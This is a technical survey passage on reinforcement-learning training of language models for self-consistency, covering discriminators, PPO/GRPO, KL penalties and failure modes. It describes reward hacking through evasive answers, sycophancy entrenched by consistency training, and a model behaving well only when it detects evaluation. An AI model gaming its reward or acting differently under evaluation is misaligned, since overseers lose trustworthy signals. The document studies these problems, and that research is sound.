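# Training language models against their own contradictions: discriminators, reinforcement learning and the stability of the loop

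## How the training loop works

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token and draws one. Models trained this way on human text write fluently, but they also contradict themselves. For example, a chatbot can mention its car in one reply and claim in the next never to have owned one. Reinforcement learning is one way to train against this. A system acts, receives a number called a reward, and changes so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. If inconsistent text lowers the reward, training should make it rarer.

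The language model being trained is called the generator, or policy, and it assigns probabilities to possible outputs. The discriminator scores the generator's outputs for consistency. It can be a small classifier, a second language model instructed to act as judge, the generator itself, or a vote among several of the generator's answers. The two form a feedback loop because the scores determine how the generator changes, and the changed generator then writes new text to be scored. The loop may settle on text that is both more consistent and better, or it may end in evasive text or gibberish.

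### Four kinds of contradiction

The simplest contradiction is between a model's reply and a text fixed in advance. *Generating Persona Consistent Dialogues by Exploiting Natural Language Inference* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a chatbot with a persona, a short list of facts about the character it plays. The character has a 2015 Honda Civic and a cat named Tom. If the chatbot replies that it has no car and rides a bike, the reply sounds natural but contradicts the persona.

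To detect such clashes Song and colleagues use natural language inference (NLI), the task of labelling a pair of texts. An NLI classifier reads a premise and a hypothesis and returns one of three labels: entailment if the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradiction if the two cannot both hold, and neutral otherwise. The reward for a reply is

$$R = \max_i E_i - \max_j C_j$$

where $E_i$ is the classifier's confidence that the reply and persona fact $i$ stand in entailment, and $C_j$ its confidence that the reply contradicts fact $j$. If the highest entailment confidence for the bicycle reply were 0.05 and the highest contradiction confidence 0.90, the reward would be −0.85. A neutral reply scores near zero. So this reward does more than discourage contradiction: it pays the chatbot for bringing up its cat.

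A speaker can also contradict an earlier line of the same conversation, including a line about something the persona never mentions. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, measure this with a separate language model as judge. The judge $J$ returns 1 for a consistent pair of lines and 0 for an inconsistent one, and the score of a conversation with lines $r_1, \dots, r_T$ is

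$$C = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\min_{i<t} J(r_i, r_t).$$

Because a new line earns the minimum of its scores against the earlier lines, it earns 0 if it conflicts with any of them. In a five-line conversation where only the fifth line conflicts with the second, lines two to five earn 1, 1, 1 and 0, and the score is 0.75.

Answers to related questions can also conflict. If a model places the cup to the left of the plate, it should place the plate to the right of the cup. *The Art of Interrogation* (2026), on spatial reasoning, pairs each question with an altered version and has a verifier score an answer to the original together with an answer to the altered version. Abdulhai and colleagues derive answers to a set of diagnostic questions from the persona, infer answers to the same questions from the conversation so far, and count the matches. This catches the inconsistency when a simulated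 patient with social anxiety gradually warms to large parties, even if no two lines directly contradict each other.

The last kind of contradiction appears when the same model answers the same question several times. The model samples its tokens at random, so its answers differ, and some contradict each other. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) compares each step of a sampled solution with the other solutions to the same problem, and gives +1 for entailment, 0 for neutral and −1 for contradiction. This method takes less work to set up because it needs no persona or other reference text, but it judges each step against the output of the model being trained.

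### Sampling and scoring

At the start of each pass through the loop, the generator uses its current parameters to sample one or more replies to each prompt in a batch. The discriminator then gives each reply a numerical score, which is the only output the training algorithm requires from it. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) distinguishes discriminative scorers, which have an extra output layer that produces a single number, from generative judges, which write out a verdict, often with a critique.

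Some discriminators score pairs of replies, so the algorithm needs a rule for turning pair scores into scores for individual replies. One option is to average the scores from all the pairs that include a given reply. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* uses a weighted average, in which the weight of each comparison depends on the reward the other reply earned for its final answer.

Most systems mix the consistency score with a score for quality, and the way they mix them matters. Song and colleagues take a weighted sum of the NLI reward and a reward for sounding human. With a sum, a dull but consistent reply can make up for its dullness. *MOCC-R1* (2026), on training a model to write counsellors' replies, avoids this by multiplying:

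$$r_{\text{final}} = r_{\text{outcome}}\,[\alpha + (1-\alpha)\, r_{\text{consistency}}]$$

Here $r_{\text{outcome}}$ scores the quality of the reply, $r_{\text{consistency}}$ scores how well the reply agrees with the model's reasoning, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the share of the quality reward that a completely inconsistent reply keeps. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a good reply (quality 0.8) with consistency 0 gets a reward of 0.4. A reply with quality 0 gets no reward, whatever its consistency.

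### From scores to a changed generator

The next step turns scores into advantages. An advantage says how much better a sample did than expected, so a score of 0.7 counts as good news if the usual score is 0.5 and as bad news if it is 0.9. The generator's parameters then move in the direction of the policy gradient, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, estimate by averaging over the $N$ tokens in a batch of samples:

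$$g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} A_n\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(w_n \mid c_n).$$

The generator, with parameters $\theta$, assigns probability $\pi_\theta(w_n \mid c_n)$ to token $w_n$ after the text $c_n$. Moving the parameters along the gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ makes that token more likely. If the token's estimated advantage $A_n$ is positive, the update makes the sampled token more likely, and if it is negative, less likely. The formula doesn't require a derivative of the discriminator, so a classifier's label or a majority vote can serve as the reward.

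Sampling is slow, so it is tempting to take many gradient steps on one batch. Schulman and colleagues found that this often leads to "destructively large policy updates". Their remedy, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), compares the new generator with the one that wrote the samples through the ratio $\rho_n$, the token's probability under the new generator divided by its probability under the old one, and maximises

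$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\min\left(\rho_n A_n,\ \bar\rho_n A_n\right).$$

The clipped ratio $\bar\rho_n$ equals $\rho_n$ when $\rho_n$ is between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, and the nearest end of that range otherwise. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, making a token with a positive advantage more likely stops improving the objective once the token is 20 per cent more likely than before. Making a token with a negative advantage less likely stops improving it once the token is 20 per cent less likely. If a token's probability has moved in the wrong direction, taking the minimum ensures that the full correction still applies. On seven simulated robotics tasks, clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82 on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. The same method without clipping or any other penalty averaged −0.39.

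PPO usually estimates advantages with a value model, a second network about as large as the generator that predicts the reward to come. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which does without it. GRPO samples a group of $G$ replies to the same prompt and uses the group as its own yardstick:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{s}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of reply $i$, $\mu$ the mean of the group's $G$ rewards and $s$ their standard deviation. These advantages then enter PPO's clipped objective. In the standard form every token of a reply receives the same advantage, so a contradiction in the last sentence also counts against a blameless opening. Scoring each step separately, as *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* does, spreads the blame more precisely.

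As an invented example, suppose a chatbot whose persona describes it as a vegetarian is asked what it cooked last night. The generator writes four replies. For simplicity, assume that these are the only replies it can write, that each starts with probability 0.25, and that one gradient step of size 0.5 acts directly on their log-odds.

| Reply | Consistency score | Advantage | Probability after one step |
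|---|---|---|---|
| Lentil stew, since I don't eat meat. | 0.9 | +1.26 | 0.29 |
| Something quick, I was tired. | 0.7 | +0.63 | 0.27 |
| My brother came over and made us his fish pie. | 0.3 | −0.63 | 0.23 |
| A steak, medium rare. | 0.1 | −1.26 | 0.21 |

The mean score is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.316, so the first reply's advantage is 0.4/0.316, or 1.26. The stew reply becomes more likely and the steak reply less likely, as intended. The second reply also becomes more likely, although it contains almost no information. Another step on the same batch would raise the stew reply's probability to about 0.34, or 1.34 times its starting value. This exceeds the limit of 1.2, so the reply's term in the clipped objective becomes constant and stops contributing to the gradient.

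Dividing by the standard deviation hides how far apart the scores were. Scores of 0.52, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.48 would have produced the same four advantages. The generator therefore moves as far when the discriminator's scores barely differ as when they reflect a plain contradiction, and noise in the scores affects training as much as real differences do. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that drops the division. The advantages for the scores above then shrink to 0.02, 0.01, -0.01 and -0.02. Lambert notes that the variant also weakens the signal from hard questions on which only one or two samples succeed.

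### The KL penalty

Clipping limits each update but not the total distance over thousands of updates. For that, many systems add a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, subtract it from the reward:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

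Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the reply, $r$ the score from a learned reward model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ a frozen reference model (usually the generator as it stood before reinforcement learning), and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. With $\beta = 0.1$, a reply that is twenty times as likely under the generator as under the reference model has a penalty of 0.1 × log 20, about 0.3. The average of the log term over the generator's own replies is the KL divergence.

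Ziegler and colleagues use the penalty for several purposes. It preserves variety in the outputs and keeps the generator near the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are valid. In their style experiments, the penalty was also needed to keep the text coherent and on topic, because the human raters judged only the style. A consistency reward leaves a similar gap, because a contradiction checker would not necessarily penalize bad prose.

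*DeepSeekMath* subtracts the penalty from the training objective instead of the reward, with a coefficient of 0.04. Its iterative version also resets the reference model to the current generator at the start of each round, so the penalty limits drift within a round, but drift can add up across rounds. Lambert reports that more recent work on reasoning often omits the penalty. *LANG* (2026), on reasoning in several languages, sets $\beta$ to zero and calls this common practice. However, the reward in *LANG* requires the final answer to match a known correct one. A run that rewards only consistency has no such check, so the practice does not obviously carry over.

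After the update, the generator writes a new batch of samples, and the next pass begins. The old samples are no longer much use because they show what the previous generator tended to write.

### Learning a score from pairs

A discriminator need not come with a ready-made scale. A preference model learns one from pairs of outputs in which one member is marked as better. The usual basis is the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a difference between two scores into a probability:

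$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_c) - r_\phi(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The preferred reply is $y_c$, the rejected one is $y_r$, and $r_\phi$ is the score from a model with parameters $\phi$. Training minimises the loss $-\log \sigma(r_\phi(x,y_c) - r_\phi(x,y_r))$, averaged over all pairs. If the model scores the preferred reply one point higher than the rejected one, it gives the correct order a probability of 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If it scores the preferred reply one point lower, the loss is 1.31, and the gradient step raises that reply's score relative to the other. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change it. Such scores suit GRPO, which subtracts the group's mean and so removes any constant.

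To train a preference model on consistency, someone has to rank a consistent output above a contradictory one. For the vegetarian, the stew ranks above the steak. A ranking of more than two replies can be split into pairs in different ways. *RoleRMBench & RoleRM* (2025) examines this choice for role-play, where annotators rank several replies by quality, including how well they stay in character. Four ranked replies yield three pairs if each is compared only with its neighbours in the ranking, or six if each is compared with every other. Using only neighbouring pairs teaches the model fine distinctions with fewer comparisons, but may make it worse at judging large differences in quality.

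A fixed rule can also do the ranking. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) compares answers to legal questions on four points in order: whether the model answers or declines, whether the supplied text supports the answer, whether the answer is correct, and whether it is complete. The first point on which two answers differ decides the pair, and ties are discarded. If the supplied text cannot settle the question, only the first point counts, and declining wins. Out of 3,600 comparisons, 1,220 gave a usable pair. Because support comes before correctness, a wrong answer that the text supports beats a correct answer that it doesn't. A preference model fitted to these pairs learns the same priorities.

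### Four arrangements

Systems of this kind differ most in what can change the discriminator while the generator trains. Four arrangements cover the evidence.

A fixed discriminator scores the generator's text and returns those scores to the generator, but its own parameters never change. The NLI classifier of Song and colleagues and the separate judge of Abdulhai and colleagues both work this way, rewarding persona consistency in dialogue experiments. Because the discriminator stays the same, scores from early and late in training are comparable. However, Pan and colleagues point out that as training proceeds, the generator produces text increasingly unlike anything the discriminator has learned from, so the discriminator has to extrapolate, and small changes of wording can shift its scores considerably.

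A co-trained discriminator learns from the generator's new outputs as training goes on. Ziegler and colleagues kept collecting human choices among fresh samples and retrained the reward model 19 times during a run. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) automates the process for mathematics. In each training step, the generator takes a GRPO update. A rule that checks final answers picks out a correct solution, an assistant language model rewrites it into an incorrect one, and the discriminator takes a step on the Bradley–Terry loss for the pair. Changes in either model therefore affect how the other is trained.

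Retraining a scorer requires labels as well as new text. Song and colleagues use two scorers. They retrain the first, which judges whether a reply sounds human, throughout. Its labels are automatic, since human replies count as natural and generated ones as unnatural. They leave the second, an NLI classifier, fixed because there is no similarly easy way to label whether a new reply contradicts a persona. Co-training a contradiction detector requires a source of labels that does not depend on the detector itself.

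In the self-judge arrangement, the same parameters write and judge, so there is no second model. In *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, the model in training is asked whether a step from one of its solutions agrees with another solution, and its labels feed into its own reward. An update meant to improve the writing also changes the judging, although no part of the reward measures how well the model judges. Using a frozen copy of the starting model as the judge avoids this, and the copy counts as a fixed discriminator even though it began as the same network.

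With a majority-vote reward, the discriminator has no parameters. The generator answers a question several times, and the most frequent answer is provisionally treated as correct. Samples that match it receive a reward of 1, and the others receive 0. Suppose three samples name Sydney as the capital of Australia and one names Canberra. GRPO gives each Sydney sample an advantage of +0.58 and the Canberra sample −1.73, which makes the correct answer less likely and the next vote more lopsided. The generator's own probabilities thus feed back into the reward, and under certain conditions this continues until the generator produces only one answer. *ConsistRM* (2026) applies a related idea to training judges. It derives provisional labels from the consistency of a judge's own preferences and adds a reward for written critiques that agree in meaning.

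### Four ways to fail

Reward hacking occurs when the training reward rises but what it was meant to measure does not improve or gets worse. For example, a travel assistant that loses points for contradicting its earlier lines might learn to answer every question about opening hours by saying that they can vary. It would get a perfect consistency score for useless answers. Researchers cannot detect this from the reward alone, so they need an oracle, a trusted outside measure of correctness or quality. Lambert distinguishes reward hacking from ordinary overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but poorly on new ones of the same kind. The travel assistant would score just as well on new questions because the measure itself is flawed.

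In mode collapse, the generator concentrates on one or a few outputs. A model that once proposed dozens of names for a sailing boat might end up proposing Serenity every time. Repeated samples then agree completely, so they all earn the full majority-vote reward. Under GRPO, the collapse also tends to persist, because when all the samples in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the reward contributes nothing to the update.

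In language drift, the generator's text moves away from natural language. For example, a chatbot asked about pets might reply "cat Tom cat have Tom yes" because the NLI classifier happens to give that string a high entailment score. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) reports that standard reinforcement learning frequently led to malformed gibberish, even after an extensive search over training settings, including the strength of the KL penalty.

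Evaluator drift is a change in the discriminator's judgements during training. A model that judges its own output might at first mark "I have never owned a car" and "I sold my car last year" as a contradiction, then mark the same pair as neutral a thousand updates later. The measured contradiction rate would fall even though the generator still produced both sentences. Running the current discriminator at intervals on a fixed set of human-labelled pairs would expose the change, provided those pairs stay out of training.

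## What a contradiction reveals, and what consistency leaves open

Checking a language model's factual claims usually requires an answer key or a person willing to look things up, but a contradiction reveals an error without either. If a model writes that the researcher William T. Freeman was born in 1955 and, when prompted again, that he was born in 1960, at least one of the sentences is false, and a reader can tell without knowing his birth year. Mündler, He and colleagues (2023) built a detector on this argument in *Self-Contradictory Hallucinations of LLMs*. They had four models write encyclopaedia-style descriptions, then had each model write its sentences again from the same preceding text, with one fact left blank for it to fill in. Depending on the model, between 15.7 and 22.9 per cent of sentences produced at least one contradiction. For 35.2 per cent of ChatGPT's contradictions,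 annotators could not confirm or refute the disputed information online, so a web search would not have caught them all.

The inference requires both sentences to be about the same thing at the same time. "The shop is open" and "the shop is closed" can both be true an hour apart, so Mündler and colleagues hold the context fixed. Even then, a contradiction shows only that at least one of the sentences is false. Freeman was born in 1957, so both dates are wrong. The annotators found both sentences false in 63.1 per cent of ChatGPT's contradictions, and rewarding either sentence in those pairs would have rewarded a falsehood.

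### Eight labellings, four consistent, one correct

Let $p$ be "the Danube flows through Vienna" and $q$ be "the Danube flows through Prague". A model can label $p$, $q$ and "$p$ and $q$" true or false in eight ways. In four of them, the label on "$p$ and $q$" is consistent with the other two. Only one of those four is correct, because the Danube flows through Vienna but not Prague.

| $p$ | $q$ | $p$ and $q$ | Consistent? | Wrong labels |
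|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | yes | 2 |
| true | false | false | yes | 0 |
| false | true | false | yes | 2 |
| false | false | false | yes | 1 |
| true | true | false | no | 1 |
| true | false | true | no | 1 |
| false | true | true | no | 3 |
| false | false | true | no | 2 |

A contradiction detector rejects the bottom four rows but gives no basis for ranking the top four. Rejecting the bottom rows helps a little on average, since the consistent rows average 1.25 wrong labels and the inconsistent ones 1.75. But a particular repair can add an error. The fifth row has one wrong label, and changing any single label removes the contradiction. All three changes earn the same consistency reward, but only changing $q$ gives the correct row, and changing either of the others leaves two wrong labels.

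Adding statements doesn't guarantee that a consistent labelling is correct. Ten logically independent statements have 1,024 consistent true-or-false labellings, only one of which is correct. There are still 1,024 however many combinations of the statements the detector also checks.

Consistency alone doesn't determine which statements are true, so a method needs something else to decide, such as information the model has already learned. *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability* (Akyürek, Akyürek et al., 2024) starts from a statement and has the model write others that follow from it or contradict it. The model then estimates how likely each statement is to be true. Of all the consistent ways to label the statements true or false, the method chooses the one whose label probabilities have the highest product, then fine-tunes the model on the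 result.

Suppose the model gives $p$ a probability of 0.9, $q$ 0.6 and "$p$ and $q$" 0.2. Labelling each statement separately gives true, true and false, which is inconsistent. Among the consistent rows, the correct one, with $p$ true and the other two statements false, has a product of 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.288. The all-true row has a product of 0.108, so the rule picks the correct row and fixes the mistake about Prague. If the model gave "$p$ and $q$" a probability of 0.5 instead, the all-true row would have the higher product, 0.27 against 0.18, and the mistake would remain. The rule changes the model's less confident judgements to fit its more confident ones, so it improves accuracy only if the more confident judgements are more likely to be true.

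On CREAK, a set of true and false claims about people, places and things, this training raised the accuracy of Llama-2-7B from 71.7 to 83.5 per cent without any human labels. Without the consistency step, accuracy was 77.5 per cent. However, training on only the model's starting statements, with nothing derived from them, gave 80.0 per cent, not significantly worse than the full method. Much of the gain may therefore have little to do with resolving contradictions.

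Akyürek and colleagues also prove that accuracy on a question rises if the model answers related starting questions correctly with probability at least $p^*$, and if seeing a correct starting answer multiplies the model's chance of answering the question correctly by at least $1/p^*$. For example, if the starting answers are right 80 per cent of the time, seeing a correct one must raise a 50 per cent chance to at least 62.5 per cent. The proof covers a simplified version of the method that omits the consistency check, so it supports training a model on its own related statements more than removing contradictions.

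### Consistent falsehood

A model that wrongly puts Prague on the Danube in every context and every wording never contradicts itself. Mündler and colleagues acknowledge that their detector cannot find errors a model makes consistently.

Training for consistency can also make a stable fault worse. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) took 108 models deliberately fine-tuned to misbehave and applied seven methods for making a model agree with itself. One of the faults was sycophancy, agreeing with users who are wrong, for example by confirming a user's claim that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8 (it is 6). Every method increased sycophancy more often than it reduced it, with reductions in only 12 to 42 per cent of runs. Reward hacking mostly fell, and two of the methods reduced it in 80 per cent of runs. Their explanation is that pressure towards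 agreement suppresses behaviour that varies from sample to sample and reinforces behaviour that doesn't.

These methods fine-tune on the model's own outputs or internal activations, and none uses a contradiction detector as a reward in reinforcement learning. Africa and Mani found that fine-tuning on model-written answers, without selecting for consistency, accounts for much of the reduction in unstable faults. The sycophancy result is more worrying for a consistency reward, because selecting for consistency seems to contribute to it.

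### Two early proposals

The idea of having a model judge its own answers is older than most of the evidence. *Naive self-supervised approaches to truthful AI*, a short forum post from October 2021 (ryan_greenblatt, 2021), describes a scheme in which a model such as GPT-3 answers questions and a copy of it, prompted as a judge, labels each answer truthful or untruthful. Training, probably by reinforcement learning, then makes answers labelled truthful more common. The scheme needs a supply of questions but no human labels. It targets contradictions between a model's answers and the same model's verdicts on them.

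The post predicts only a small improvement in truthfulness and says the model would likely "adapt the style of answers to appear more truthful to itself". For example, the judge might favour an answer that opens with "according to most historians" even if it is no more accurate. It was also unclear whether any real gain would extend beyond the training questions. Later experiments with self-judging models are relevant to both doubts. One suggested extension, giving the judge relevant passages from a source such as Wikipedia, would add outside evidence, which logic alone cannot supply.

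A commenter replied that reinforcement learning might be unnecessary, because one could fine-tune the model on the answers that the judge accepts. For a single batch, the two methods are nearly the same. If accepted answers earn 1, rejected answers earn 0 and no average is subtracted from the rewards, the policy gradient points in exactly the same direction as fine-tuning on the accepted answers. They differ afterwards, because reinforcement learning samples new answers from the updated model and has the judge score those too. Another comment questioned whether this is worth doing with a very large model, which needs to change only slightly. A single round of fine-tuning has no feedback loop that could spiral, but the judge also never scores the updated model's answers.

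A second forum proposal, *Automating Consistency*, addresses chatbots that say something false and then invent reasons for it. After the model makes a claim and offers statements to support it, the procedure removes the conversation and asks the model separately whether each statement is true and whether it would support the claim if it were. If the model answers "no" to either question, the original output receives a large penalty. The procedure then applies the same test to the supporting statements, to their own support, and so on.

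The two questions detect different faults. If a model's answer is that whales are fish because they live in the sea, the reason is true but doesn't establish the claim. If the reason is instead that every animal with fins is a fish, it would establish the claim but is false. Removing the context matters because a model is likely to keep defending a claim it has just defended.

The recursion takes a lot of compute, though. With three supporting statements for every claim, four levels produce 120 statements and 240 questions. It also has to stop at statements that the model accepts without further support. A false belief that the model holds in every context passes the check at every level.

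### A general formulation

*Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) gathers such schemes into one framework. It starts from the premise that ordinary training scores each answer separately, while some faults show up only when answers are compared. For example, a user who suggests that the flavouring MSG is safe hears that it is totally safe, while a user who suggests that it is harmful hears that one should not eat too much of it. Each reply might pass if scored on its own.

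Their remedy is a consistency function $\phi$ that scores a set of inputs together with the model's outputs. For a pair, one version is

$$\phi = \mathbb{1}\big[R(x_1,x_2) \rightarrow S(y_1,y_2)\big] - 1.$$

$R$ is a relation between the inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$, such as "these are the same question with different hints about the user's opinion". $S$ is the relation that the outputs $y_1$ and $y_2$ should have when $R$ holds, such as "these mean the same". The bracket is 1 if the rule holds and 0 if it fails, so a consistent pair scores 0 and an inconsistent pair scores −1. The average of $\phi$ is therefore the negative of the contradiction rate.

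There are two main ways to use it. Let $L(\theta)$ be an ordinary training objective for a model with parameters $\theta$, for instance how well it predicts human text. A hard constraint maximises $L(\theta)$ among models whose average $\phi$ is exactly 0. A soft constraint lets the model trade one against the other:

$$\max_\theta \; L(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\phi].$$

Here $\mathbb{E}[\phi]$ is the average of $\phi$ over the model's own outputs, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily a contradiction is penalized. In their March 2026 preprint, Pres and colleagues write that hard constraints are difficult to train for directly, so in practice a system samples outputs and discards those that violate the constraint. Soft constraints suit reinforcement learning, with $\phi$ as the reward. A third option is to sample answers, filter them for consistency and fine-tune on those that remain, which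 is close to the commenter's 2021 suggestion.

### Objections and replies

Pres and colleagues consider the objection that the framework only moves the difficulty, because somebody still has to specify $\phi$. They reply that current language models can recognise whether two answers agree, which is much easier than writing good answers.

Their own example suggests that the specification also needs care. For factual consistency, they require that contradictory statements receive contradictory verdicts. This works in their setting, where the model has just learned the first statement as a fact, but it can fail for other pairs because two contradictory statements can both be false. Both of Freeman's birth dates are false, so a model that correctly rejected both would score −1. A safer rule would penalize the model only when it accepts both statements.

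Evasion is a more serious problem. A model can satisfy $\phi$ by giving answers too cautious to contradict anything, as the travel assistant did by always replying that opening hours can vary.

Suppose a model that gives specific answers scores 0.8 on the ordinary objective and contradicts itself on 20 per cent of pairs, while an evasive model scores 0.5 and never contradicts itself. Under the soft constraint, the specific model scores $0.8 - 0.2\lambda$ and the evasive one still scores 0.5, so the evasive model scores higher once $\lambda$ exceeds 1.5. The hard constraint rules out the specific model, leaving the evasive one as the better of the two. A model that was both specific and consistent would score higher than either, but training may reach the evasive one first. How evasion becomes more probable at each step of training is a question for the theory of optimisation against a discriminator.

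Pres and colleagues accept that consistency should not be the only objective and offer two safeguards. The first is to train for helpfulness and specificity at the same time. If that lowered the evasive model's ordinary objective to 0.2, the evasive model would score higher overall only above $\lambda = 3$. The second is to add consistency training at the end, with a penalty for drifting from the original model. The penalty protects specific answers only where the original model gave them.

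Evasion can be hard to distinguish from honest repair. When the detector of Mündler and colleagues finds the two birth dates, their system rewrites the sentence to say that Freeman was born in the United States. The new sentence is true but omits the date. Their measure of informativeness counts sentences that trigger no contradiction, so it counts this one despite the omission. By that measure, ChatGPT's revised texts kept 100.8 per cent of their informative content. To rule out evasion, an experiment would also have to count the claims.

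Pres and colleagues also discuss whether enforcing consistency could harm a model's other abilities. They regard it as an open empirical question when consistency becomes harmful rigidity, since some tasks call for different answers in different contexts. Another worry is that more data and larger models have often outperformed hand-designed structure in neural networks. Pres and colleagues answer that their constraints act on behaviour and leave the architecture unchanged.

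Pres and colleagues also raise two safety concerns in their preprint. They recommend using human feedback sparingly because, if people's judgements define $\phi$, a model may learn explanations that persuade people without being accurate. Strong pressure for consistency might also lead a model to form a stable representation of itself, which could help it recognise when it is being evaluated and behave well only then. They reply that a model able to describe its own behaviour reliably should be easier to oversee, and that deception is harder to keep up across many linked questions. That reply is convincing only if the training compares a model's descriptions with what it does, because descriptions that agree with one another could all be false.

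The sycophancy results also challenge the case. Pres and colleagues treat sycophancy as a failure of consistency and propose training the model to give the same answer whatever the user believes. One of the seven methods in Africa and Mani's experiments does almost exactly this, and it too made sycophancy worse more often than better. The later version of the position paper cites this finding but doesn't resolve the problem.

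### How well detectors find contradictions

There is some direct evidence that checking is easier than answering. In *Solving versus Verifying*, Sadowski and Chudziak (2026) inserted contradictions into descriptions of US tax cases, such as a couple filing both jointly and separately. Four models that solved about 90 per cent or more of the original cases, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, could return no answer, but did so for at most 15 per cent of the contradictory cases. They usually computed a tax bill as if nothing were wrong. When the same models were asked only to check the facts, they flagged 75 to 83 per cent of the contradictions. A separate judging step can therefore extract information that a model doesn't use when it answers.

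The wording of the prompt seems to matter a good deal. Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026), in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, gave sixteen open-weight models chains of if-then rules with one contradictory premise. The models trained to follow instructions but not to reason at length almost never chose the expected answer, "Indeterminate". But the prompt did not tell them to use that label for conflicting premises, so the low scores partly reflect how the models interpreted the instructions.

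A discriminator can fail by missing contradictions or by flagging consistent text. Recall is the share of real contradictions that it flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are real. F1 combines the two and is high only if both are high. On pairs of sentences by ChatGPT, Mündler and colleagues measured an F1 of 86.5 per cent for GPT-4 and 83.7 per cent for ChatGPT itself. The open models of 2023 scored much lower, mostly because they missed contradictions. Vicuna-13B flagged only a quarter of them.

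Contradictions are harder to detect in whole documents, because the conflicting sentences may be pages apart. ContraDoc is a benchmark of 449 documents with a contradiction and 442 without. In *Think Wider, Detect Sharper*, Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct to detect contradictions in documents, first on worked reasoning from a stronger model and then with GRPO. The reward combined correctness, formatting and the share of the document's sentences that the model's reasoning referred to. Accuracy at deciding whether a document contradicts itself and finding the evidence rose from 38.5 to 51.1 per cent.

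The starting figure comes from prompting the model to reason step by step. Without that prompt, the untrained model scored 48.1 per cent, mainly by answering "no" to almost everything. Always answering "no" would score 49.6 per cent, so accuracy is a poor guide here. Recall gives a better idea of what the model learned. It was 10.0 per cent for the untrained model without the prompt and 45.2 per cent for the trained model. On the plain yes-or-no question, accuracy rose from 52.1 to 62.7 per cent.

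Larger models do better. In *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o, now an older model, was 68.0 per cent accurate at judging whether a document was inconsistent, with false alarms on 39.9 per cent of the consistent documents. Asking it to review its answer raised accuracy to 76.5 per cent and cut false alarms to 14.4 per cent, but also lowered recall. The newer GPT-5.4-mini reached an F1 of 90 to 95 per cent at recognising conflicting evidence in *ConflictScore* (2026). Results look worse on real, unaltered documents. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (2026), the best combination of model and prompt had a precision of 26.3 per cent, so roughly three of every four reported contradictions were false alarms.

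| Detector and material | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, sentence pairs (Mündler and colleagues) | 91.3% | 82.1% |
| Llama 3.1-8B after training, documents, yes or no (Chen and colleagues) | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| GPT-4o, documents, asked once (Tan and colleagues) | 64.2% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4o, documents, after self-review (Tan and colleagues) | 81.5% | 67.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, conflicting evidence (*ConflictScore*) | 88.7–99.7% | 81.6–93.1% |

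Part of the gap between benchmarks and real documents may come from how researchers make the test cases. *Beyond Imitation* (2026), which tests automated peer reviewers on contradictions, lists creating more natural errors as a goal for future work. Another part comes from how often contradictions occur. If a detector flags 80 per cent of contradictory pairs and 10 per cent of consistent ones, 89 per cent of its flags are right when half of all pairs are contradictory, but only 14 per cent are right when 2 per cent of pairs are. In a training loop that works, the generator contradicts itself less often over time, so a growing share of the penalties falls on consistent text even though the detector hasn't changed.

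The detector in *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) wrongly flagged as contradictions 11.3 per cent of pairs in which one text supported the other, but 30.7 per cent of pairs in which the evidence was inconclusive. If such a detector were used as a reward, it would wrongly penalise a generator more often for adding something new than for repeating what it had already said.

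## Theory of a separate discriminator

If the discriminator is fixed, the reward for a given reply is fixed too, so training is an ordinary optimisation problem with a solution that can be derived in a short calculation. A real run may stop before reaching that solution, but the solution shows the direction in which training moves the generator. If the discriminator is trained alongside the generator, the rewards change while the generator is learning from them, and the two models may keep adjusting to each other without converging.

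### The optimum for a fixed discriminator

Take a single prompt and let $R(y)$ be the discriminator's reward for reply $y$. The generator's objective is its average reward minus the KL penalty:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,R(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

Now multiply each reply's reference probability by $\exp(R(y)/\beta)$, and divide by the total $Z$ so that the results sum to 1:

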